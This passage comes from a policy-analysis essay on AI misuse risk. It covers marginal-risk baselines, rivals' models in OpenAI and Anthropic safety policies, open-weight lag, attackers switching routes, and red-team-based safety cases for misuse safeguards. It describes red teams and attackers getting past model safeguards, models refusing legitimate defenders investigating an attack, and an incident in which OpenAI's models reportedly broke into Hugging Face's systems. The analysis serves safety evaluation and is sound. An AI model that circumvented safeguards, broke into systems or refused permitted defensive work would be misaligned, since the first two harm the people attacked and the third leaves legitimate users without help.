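Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that marginal risk alone can't determine whether to release a model. Their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it covers only known risks, so the comparison omits any route that nobody has listed. They also warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, because users sometimes get past its safeguards. An open-weight model adds less risk if the closed alternative's safeguards are easy to bypass.

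### Five releases that each add two points

The comparison has a weakness when every developer uses it. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success without AI. Five developers then release models one after another, each slightly more useful to him than the last.

| Release | Attacker's best chance | Added to the previous model | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | | |
| First | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
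| Second | 14% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 16% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 18% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 20% | 2 points | 10 points |

If each developer adds safeguards only when its model raises the attacker's chance of success by at least 5 points over what is already available, none of them ever adds safeguards, and the attacker's chance doubles. This happens even though each developer measures its own model's effect correctly, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

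Trials with people would probably also fail to detect the individual steps. To have a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12% at the usual significance level, evaluators would need about 6,350 people in each group. Detecting the whole rise from 10% to 20% would take about 325 per group. All five developers could run trials much larger than any published so far and truthfully report no significant difference from the previous model.

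The same problem can arise without any small steps. Suppose five developers each have a model that would raise the attacker's chance from 10% to 20%. If the other four models will be released anyway, the fifth adds nothing, and every developer can say this about its own model. Yet holding back all five would prevent the entire increase. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. The less cautious company's model then becomes the baseline for everyone else's.

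One remedy is to compare every model with a fixed starting point. In the table, a developer who did this would see the total pass 5 points at the third release. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' definition, which allows comparison with older technology or any other relevant reference point.

A fixed baseline also has faults. A sixth model no better than the fifth would still show a 10-point increase, even though withholding it would not reduce the attacker's chance of success. A 5-point limit on the total would also allow the first two developers to release their models but block the third, which favors developers who release earlier.

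The two baselines suit different decisions. A developer deciding alone needs to know what its own release would change, which the comparison with existing models measures. A government deciding whether all models at some capability level need safeguards should look at the total, because its rule would apply to every developer at once. An evaluation that reports only the comparison with existing models is of little use to the government.

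### How rules and policies count rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses both baselines. It has two capability thresholds, High for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and Critical for those that pose a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic training meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. Because that date is fixed, the comparison includes the combined effect of many small improvements since then.

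The baseline does change when OpenAI decides what safeguards such a model needs. Its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of those models' safeguards. A separate clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

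Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI published it. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival does prevent the worst outcome, because if two companies both followed it, neither could justify dropping below the other. But both could drop to just above the least careful company in the market. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests and a rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 45% and still meet the requirement. The only real obstacle would be its own judgement about the overall risk, which starts from a level of risk that the rival has already raised.

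Confirming the facts about a rival may be harder than the clause suggests. In a November 2026 essay, described in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. OpenAI would probably find it easier to invoke the clause against an open-weight release, because outsiders can download the model and test how easily its safeguards can be removed, whereas they can't see how a rival monitors the users of a closed model.

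The clause may not last. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI has also taken precautions without waiting for its rivals. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

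Under version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 2026, the condition for pausing development depends on how close behind its rivals are. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's clause depends instead on how carelessly a rival has behaved, so a competitor with excellent safeguards and a nearly equal model would give OpenAI no reason to relax, but could give Anthropic a reason not to pause.

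TechFreedom (2024), a Washington think tank, objected that NIST, in the first draft of its guidance, told developers of open-weight models to add safeguards whether or not closed models posed comparable risks. It wanted NIST to define marginal risk as the NTIA, another federal agency, does, by comparing open-weight models with closed models and other technologies. NIST's second draft, from January 2025, clarified what a marginal-risk framework means and why it matters, according to ExecutiveGov.

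CSIS summarizes the approach as comparing a model with the tools an actor already has. This is stricter than comparing it with everything on the market, since an attacker may not have a rival's model or know how to run it. The NIST guidance is voluntary, and the March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still describes it as a draft. It covers how to measure risk and does not authorize companies to lower their safeguards.

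The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it helps developers comply with a binding law, the AI Act. As Özcan and colleagues describe the final version of July 2025, it advises developers of all such models, open or closed, to adopt core safety measures before release. Since nobody can reliably monitor an open-weight model after release, the code emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. On this description, a developer's duties depend on its own model, so a rival's careless release does not excuse the developer from them.

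None of these approaches makes any one body responsible for tracking the total. In its November essay, OpenAI proposed shared standards that would require every developer to show sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold, and argued that this would keep cautious companies from falling behind. Such a standard would also deal with the five small steps, provided that the thresholds stayed fixed as models improved.

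### How far open-weight models lag

The argument from alternatives depends on how good the alternatives are. A common measure is the lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's earlier score. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at four months, and in July AISI put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

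On these figures, a developer of a closed model can expect an open-weight equivalent within months. But an attacker can't use that equivalent until it exists. If the closed model raises an attacker's chance of success by 15 percentage points and a substitute arrives four months later, the marginal risk is 15 points for those four months and then falls to zero. The lag therefore measures how long a closed model's contribution lasts, not its size.

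Past lags also do not reliably predict the next one. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that recent releases gave mixed evidence, with the Chinese company DeepSeek closing the gap while Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, gives a reason to expect substitutes to keep arriving. Training the best model costs more and more, but reaching any fixed level of performance gets rapidly cheaper. By her account, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Someone who needs a certain amount of help with Route A only needs a model that reaches that level, even if better models have come out since.

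Her argument supports the claim that a closed model's advantage will disappear, but an early open release can still do harm. It gives everyone the capability sooner, including attackers who could never have used the closed version.

### What a lag in scores leaves out

Two models with almost the same average score can be very different substitutes. The next example compares a new model with two rivals, X and Y.

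| Chance of success | Without AI | New model | Rival X | Rival Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Route B | 4% | 25% | 8% | 15% |
| Route C | 2% | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Average | 5.3% | 14.3% | 13.7% | 13.3% |
| Best route | 10% | 25% | 23% | 15% |

X and Y both score a point or less below the new model on average. The new model adds 2 points to the attacker's best chance if X is the only alternative, and 10 points if Y is.

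Testing only Route B would wrongly make Y look like the closer substitute, because Y trails the new model by 10 points there and X trails it by 17. An attacker who loses access to the new model can use X on Route C and do almost as well. A rival's model can therefore replace the new one even if it performs poorly on the route the evaluators had in mind. Before a developer claims that its model adds little, it should test the rival's model on several routes, just as it would its own.

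The two models also need equally thorough tests. In its framework, OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to improve the model's performance. A developer has good reason to test its own model thoroughly and less reason to spend money testing a rival's. If it measures its own model at 25% and a hastily tested rival at 15%, some of the 10-point difference may come from the testing. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a developer that tests its own model poorly will find that the model adds little, whatever the alternative.

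Scores usually measure a model's ability, but attackers also care whether its safeguards will block their requests. Suppose a closed model would give an attacker a 25% chance of success without safeguards, but only 14% with them. An open-weight model that gives him a 20% chance is more useful to him, even though it is less capable. If he already has the open model, access to the safeguarded closed model doesn't improve his chance. An attacker with only the closed model would gain 6 points from getting the open one.

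Practical obstacles can favour the closed model instead. Running an open-weight model takes skill and computing power, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025 were about 400 times as large as others. Every attacker may be able to run a small model on a laptop, but it may not help him much, and he may be unable to run the largest models, which might be more useful. Published estimates of the lag between open-weight and closed models normally refer to the best open-weight model, regardless of who can run it.

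The comparison can also change after release. Suppose an open-weight model and a closed model each give an attacker a 20% chance of success, so the open-weight model's marginal risk is zero. If better safeguards later cut the closed model's figure to 12%, the open-weight model adds 8 percentage points to the attacker's chance, and nobody can recall it. A developer who cites a closed rival to show that an open release adds no risk is assuming that the rival will stay as useful to attackers as it is now. An existing open-weight model is therefore a safer point of comparison than a closed one.

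Models can also complement each other. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that models judged safe one at a time can enable misuse in combination. An existing rival model can therefore increase the marginal risk of releasing a new one. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success with neither model or with either one alone, but an 18% chance with both. The second release then adds 8 percentage points, although testing each model separately would show no uplift.

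### A suspended model and a refused defender

Withdrawing a model should show how close its substitutes are. If attackers then succeeded less often, the drop would measure how much the model had added to their success. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 might look like such a test, particularly because GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, came out around the same time.

The suspension is a poor test of substitution. Users lost one option and gained another at almost the same time, so an analyst can't use the dates to separate the two effects. The airport searches and the treaty with Cuba caused the same problem in 1973. Anthropic had also published the system card for its two models only that month, so attackers had little time to come to depend on them. Even a surge in the use of GLM-5.2 would be hard to interpret, since people try new models anyway. To show substitution,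 an analyst would need to follow the same users before and after the suspension, and attackers are the least likely to appear in such records.

In the second case, the organisation that changed models was a defender. Hugging Face runs the main public library of open-weight models. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face ran into refusals from AI models while investigating the attack, and switched to GLM-5.2. CSIS reports that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, but CSIS doesn't name the model.

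AI models refuse some requests from defenders because those requests can look like an attacker's, a problem Kapoor and colleagues raised in 2024. A request to find flaws in software may come from someone doing legitimate work or someone preparing a crime. The model's developer often can't tell which, so safeguards that refuse both make defenders' work harder.

The episode shows that refusals need not delay a capable user who has access to an open-weight model, but it provides very little evidence about attackers. Hugging Face was very well placed to switch, because its staff work with open-weight models every day and had no need to hide what they were doing. They also wanted help investigating an attack, and a model good enough for that may be a poor substitute for someone trying to carry one out. A skilled criminal group with its own computers might switch as easily, but a novice who has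 only used a chat assistant would first have to learn which models exist, get one running, and judge whether its answers were any good.

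## What blocking one route achieves

A safeguard can work perfectly on one route and still remove only a small part of the risk. Suppose attackers using an AI model succeed 30% of the time on Route A, 25% on Route B, and at most 10% on any other route. The developer then adds a safeguard that returns Route A to 10%, its success rate without AI. A test of Route A alone would show a 20-percentage-point reduction. But if every attacker switches to Route B, the overall success rate falls only 5 points, from 30% to 25%. If half switch and the rest stay on Route A, it falls 12.5 points, to 17.5%.

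If a share s of attackers switch to Route B, the gain from blocking Route A is 20 − 15s points. The developer can find the 20 by testing the safeguard, but has to test Route B as well to find the 15, which is the gap between Route B and the blocked Route A. The share s depends on how attackers behave.

A safeguard's value also depends on what else the developer has blocked. Blocking Route B alone achieves nothing here if attackers prefer Route A. But if the developer has blocked Route A and everyone has switched to Route B, bringing Route B down to 10% as well is worth another 15 points. A developer who added up what each safeguard achieves alone would value the pair at 5 points instead of 20.

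### From red-team effort to residual risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use a test of safeguards to estimate residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. The imaginary developer's AI assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer can't use an inability argument. The developer claims instead that safeguards keep the expected harm below a set threshold. The attackers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt is defined as more than two weeks spent trying to cause the harm.

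The developer first has experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests. Covering every route may be impractical, so Clymer and colleagues suggest a smaller set with requests for each stage, in the proportions that a real attacker would use. The developer can estimate those proportions from expert advice and uplift trials. The team building the safeguards doesn't see the requests, so that it can't tune the safeguards to them. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can use safer ones but has to justify the substitution, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards just as thoroughly to refuse both.

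A red team then tries to get answers to these requests. The developer records how much time each member spends getting round the safeguards and how many requests the assistant fulfils. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give).

Clymer and colleagues want any errors in this test to overstate the danger. The red team is therefore more skilled than the novices and has at least the same resources. It can reword requests and start with the easiest ones, while a real attacker needs answers to the specific requests his plan depends on. Contractors earn a bonus for succeeding and own no shares in the company, so they have no financial reason to hold back.

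An uplift model turns the results into an estimate of risk. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, the damage per success, how much time attackers are willing to spend, and their chance of success after a given time. Much as Murray and colleagues did, the developer combines these estimates to calculate the expected damage per year without the assistant and with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference between the two is the uplift.

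The model represents safeguards as a delay. The developer can work out the length of the delay from an estimate of how many requests a novice would make each week. If getting four weeks' worth of requests past the safeguards takes an extra eight weeks, the novice has the same chance of success after twelve weeks with the protected assistant as after four weeks with the unprotected one.

The following invented example has 100 attempts a year on Route A and safeguards that triple the time everything takes.

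| Time the attacker will spend | People | Success without the assistant | Success with it, unprotected | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 80 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 20 | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Total successes | | 1 | 14 | 2 |

The safeguards reduce the assistant's uplift from 13 successes a year to 1. Most of the reduction comes from the 80 people who run out of patience after four weeks. In that time they now make less progress than they used to make in a week and a half, which in the model is too little for anyone to succeed.

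### Where a missing route enters the argument

The safety case breaks its conclusion into smaller claims, and a missing route could make several of them false. Claim C1 is that the assistant can push the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one pathway, called Y. The evidence for C1 is experts' assessment of the model's capability tests. If the assistant also helps people along another pathway, the conclusion can be wrong even if every red-team result is correct.

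Claim C2.2.1.2 is that the requests represent what users would ask for on pathway Y. A pathway can include several routes, and the experts may have overlooked one. The red team is unlikely to reveal the omission, because its members score points only for requests on the list. A developer could reduce this problem by also paying them for useful requests the experts missed.

The uplift model assumes that attackers don't switch routes. It fixes the number of attempts and allows the assistant to affect risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. It also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, however long the safeguards delay them. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but say the developer can make all of them conservative.

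Suppose the assistant in the example also gives anyone a 5% chance of success within four weeks on an unlisted Route B, which has no chance of success without AI. The 80 impatient people switch to Route B, and four succeed. The other 20 stay on Route A, where their chance is 10%, and two succeed. Six people now succeed instead of two. Only one would succeed without AI, so the true uplift is 5, while the uplift in the safety case is 1.

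The same assumption can also make the risk look implausibly low. If the safeguards took so long to get round that nobody made any progress, the model would predict fewer successes with the assistant than without it (none rather than one), because it assumes that attackers never give up on the assistant and open a textbook. A developer could fix this by giving each attacker the better of his chances with and without the assistant. Adding other AI models and other routes to that comparison would account for the other ways attackers can switch.

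Clymer and colleagues recognise that a representative set of requests is hard to write when there are many routes to harm. They suggest testing a harmful task that is especially easy or close to legitimate use, chosen so that people who can't get help with it probably can't get help with other harmful tasks either. This works only if the safeguards recognise the other routes about as well as the tested one. A filter trained on examples from Route A might stop borderline requests there but miss obvious ones on Route B.

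### Testing safeguards together and reopening the case

Developers usually combine several safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report on mitigations explains why they test the safeguards separately and together. Separate tests show which safeguard has a weakness, and joint tests can reveal faults that appear only when the safeguards interact.

Some safeguards, such as account bans, are hard to test alongside the rest, because a red team that kept getting banned would have little time to test anything else. In the example safety case, the red team keeps its accounts, and the developer adds the delay each ban would have caused, using results from a separate team that tries to get round bans. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says the aim is to estimate how much the safeguards together slow attackers down. Institute staff helped write the safety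 case, so the paper explains the method but does not independently endorse it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* concludes that every current technique for managing AI risk is flawed, but that layering them can give much stronger protection. Suppose three safeguards each miss 20% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, only 0.8% of requests get past all three. If one trick defeats all three, they miss the same requests and 20% get past. Testing the safeguards together shows which figure is closer to the truth, but only for the requests in the test. Filters that detect only Route A give no protection on Route B, however many are layered.

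A safety case can also go out of date. According to the AI Security Institute, developers will probably need to adapt it when new routes emerge, when the parts of a route that don't involve AI get easier, or when someone finds a clever way past the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may track how well safeguards perform after release, because attackers develop new ways around them.

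Continued red-teaming on Route A is good at finding new ways past its safeguards, but it can easily miss the other two changes. Suppose a cheaper material raises the chance of success on Route B from 25% to 29%. If everyone blocked from Route A switches to Route B, blocking Route A now lowers the chance of success by 1 percentage point instead of 5, although the model, the safeguards and the results on Route A haven't changed. To notice this, the developer has to follow developments outside AI. The Forum lists methods for assessing several lines of attack at once among the work still to be done.

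### Does switching make safeguards pointless?

Blocking one route can reduce harm even when attackers have others. In the opening example, blocking Route A would be worthless only if every attacker switched to Route B and Route B were as good as Route A. How close a real case comes to this depends on the attackers and the alternatives open to them.

One case seems to support the pessimistic view. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert online campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The refusal therefore seems to have delayed the campaign by two weeks at most.

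Switching was probably easy for this user, whose reports described hundreds of staff and open-weight models running on the organisation's own computers. A novice working alone would have neither. But the evidence that the difficulty of switching holds many people back comes mainly from the studies of ordinary crime. It is hard to tell from a developer's records whether the same is true of AI misuse, because someone who gives up after a refusal looks the same there as someone who finds another model.

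The campaign had little visible effect, and the most-viewed meme that OpenAI found on one art-sharing site had 108 views. This isn't evidence that the refusal weakened the campaign, because the user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. OpenAI also concluded from its wider set of cases that the popularity of the posting accounts probably mattered more than the use of AI-generated content.

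Safeguards should remove more risk when attackers know only one route. If a quarter of the attackers in the opening example can switch and the rest can't, blocking Route A reduces the risk by 16.25 points. It is still largely an assumption that people misusing AI know only one route, and a model that suggests Route B to a novice would undermine it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individuals running cyber campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. But Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they don't show what a typical novice can do.

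The alternative route may also do less harm. Suppose a success on Route A causes 10 units of harm and a success on Route B causes 2. Before the safeguard, an attempt causes 3 units of harm on average. If everyone switches to Route B, the average falls to 0.5. Expected harm falls by more than 80%, even though the success rate falls by only 5 percentage points, from 30% to 25%.

Whether blocking a route can increase harm depends on what attackers want. If an attacker had already chosen the route with the highest expected harm, blocking it can't raise the expected harm. An attacker who wanted publicity or money may have picked a fairly harmless route, and his second choice could do more harm, as happened when fortified embassies led attackers to turn to assassination.

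The evidence on detection is more direct, but mixed. The user in OpenAI's case exposed the campaign by returning to a monitored model. The refusal didn't cause this, but the case shows that attackers who keep using a monitored model for part of their work risk revealing the rest. Anthropic reports banning attackers' accounts and passing intelligence to authorities and other companies.

The same report shows attackers adapting. Some used stolen access to AI services so that their activity appeared to come from the legitimate customer. A Russian espionage group used AI to check whether security products had detected its tools and to rebuild the detected ones. Detection used to force such groups to spend time and money on new tools. Automation greatly reduces both, so detection may delay them less than before.

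Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. The safeguards may have deterred attackers, but all the attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases used its other models, so some may have chosen those instead. Attackers may also have escaped notice, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been out only since June. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model and failed every time, but it also attacked about thirty other AI companies in four days.

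### The value of delay

A safeguard can prevent harm even if every attacker eventually switches to an equally effective route. Suppose attackers using Route A cause two harmful events a month. After the developer blocks Route A, they need six months to learn Route B and cause no harm in the meantime. The rate then returns to two a month, but the safeguard has prevented 12 events.

Defenders can gain more by using those six months to prepare. If they halve the success rate on Route B, the number of events settles at one a month instead of two. This lasting reduction requires both measures, because attackers would stay on Route A without the safeguard and would find Route B undefended without the preparation.

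The example safety case relies on delay in a similar way. Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if someone publishes a method that defeats all the safeguards. Novices still need time to carry out their attacks, so in the simulation three months pass before the annual risk crosses the threshold. The developer has promised to respond within one month, by repairing the safeguards or restricting access. Both periods are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary. They also say the approach would probably fail for attacks that take only a few days or a small number of requests.

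The promised one-month response period starts when the developer notices the danger. A new way past the safeguards on Route A should show up in the red team's results, but a switch to an unlisted Route B may not. If the developer takes four months to discover the switch and another month to respond, it acts two months after the risk in the simulation would have crossed the threshold.

How long blocking a route delays attackers depends on what they can use instead. OpenAI's refusal delayed a well-equipped organisation by two weeks at most. More generally, restricting a closed model's capabilities delays attackers only until a comparable open-weight model arrives, which recent estimates put at several months. The benefit to defenders is more speculative, because they need to know which route attackers will turn to next or find a defence that works on several.

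### Measures that work across routes

Some measures reduce harm whichever route an attacker takes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) uses the term "societal safeguards" for measures outside the AI model and its immediate surroundings, such as physical controls and supply-chain security. The Forum's report on mitigations gives wastewater surveillance for disease, better protective equipment and tools for finding software flaws as examples that developers could support.

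In the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, measures like these reduce either the damage from a successful attack or the chance of success, with or without AI. They don't increase the time needed to get round safeguards.

If both routes in the opening example are equally harmful, blocking Route A reduces expected harm by two-thirds when nobody switches and by a sixth when everyone does. A general measure that cuts the damage from every attack by a fifth is better only if more than 93% of attackers switch. A measure that halves the damage is better if more than a third switch.

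Even general measures have limits. Disease surveillance can help against any outbreak, including a natural one, but not against a chemical attack. A software patch stops attacks through one flaw, whether or not a model helped the attacker find it, but the attacker may be able to use another flaw or trick an employee. One espionage group in Anthropic's report used automated research to find more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. Against such a group, fixing one flaw is much like blocking one route. Clymer and colleagues suggest using AI to find and fix flaws quickly across critical infrastructure, which would leave attackers fewer alternatives.

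These measures are also largely outside a developer's control. A developer can add a filter before releasing a model, but it can't install patches on other people's computers or run a national surveillance system. A developer whose safety case depends on such measures has to show that they will be in place when the model is released.

The best available estimates of what several measures could achieve together come from the survey of experts and superforecasters that Righetti also used. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked them for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers:

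| Scenario | Annual chance of such an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete a key laboratory task | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and mandatory screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

The question was about harm by any route, so the answers should in principle allow for attackers switching between biological routes, but they don't cover a switch to another kind of attack. They are also judgements about a hypothetical future. Most respondents expected the AI capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but AI models reached at least one of them within months.

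According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

The scenario with safeguards also assumed that all frontier models had to be closed, which rules out a switch to a frontier open-weight model. A single developer that protects its own model while comparable open-weight models remain available shouldn't expect the same fall from 1.25% to 0.4%.
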